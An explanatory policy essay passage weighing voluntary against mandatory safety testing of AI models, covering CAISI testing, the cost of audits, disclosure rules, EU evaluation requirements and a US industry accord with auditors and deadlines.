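One argument for leaving guidance voluntary is that testing methods are unsettled, so a law passed now could require a poor one. Sayash Kapoor says in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Voluntary arrangements have also been useful, since five developers let CAISI test their unreleased models without a law requiring it.

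Mandatory tests might also strengthen the largest companies. OpenAI has called for binding national rules, mandatory testing of the most powerful models by CAISI, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. According to The Decoder, this reflects both real safety concerns and business interests, because a large company can more easily afford the reviews. A $1 million test would take 0.1% of a $1 billion development budget but 10% of a $10 million one. Exempting models below a capability threshold would reduce this problem.

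The critics' best evidence is Reuel and colleagues' finding that developers disclose little when they have a choice. Voluntary arrangements can also end when they become inconvenient. The Associated Press notes that developers can limit what outside evaluators see and can stop using those evaluators. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the agency that letting companies police their own models weakens independent checks, and that decisions this important to the public should be explained publicly.

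Requiring developers to disclose how they ran a test takes much less agreement than requiring them to pass it. A pass requirement needs an agreed test and an agreed pass mark, and the guidance has mostly avoided setting pass marks. Under a disclosure requirement, a developer could allow one try or five, as long as it stated which. This would add little work, since a competent evaluator already has the settings in its logs.

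Some details are too dangerous to publish, and disclosure has other limits. Companies may respond with standard phrases like those in the last column of the system card table, so the rule would have to require numbers. Readers may also ignore what companies disclose, which is a good reason to run the purchasing experiment before assuming that disclosure leads to better choices.

The EU has gone further than the United States by requiring evaluations, but its example does not yet settle the argument because enforcement began only a few months ago. The requirements may also give regulators more information but leave buyers with the same bare scores, because the public sees at most a summary of a Model Report.

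The United States is trying another voluntary approach, an accord that six companies signed in September. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has named an auditor, but they will learn more if the auditor also reports which guidance it used, how many tries it allowed and whether the safeguards were on.
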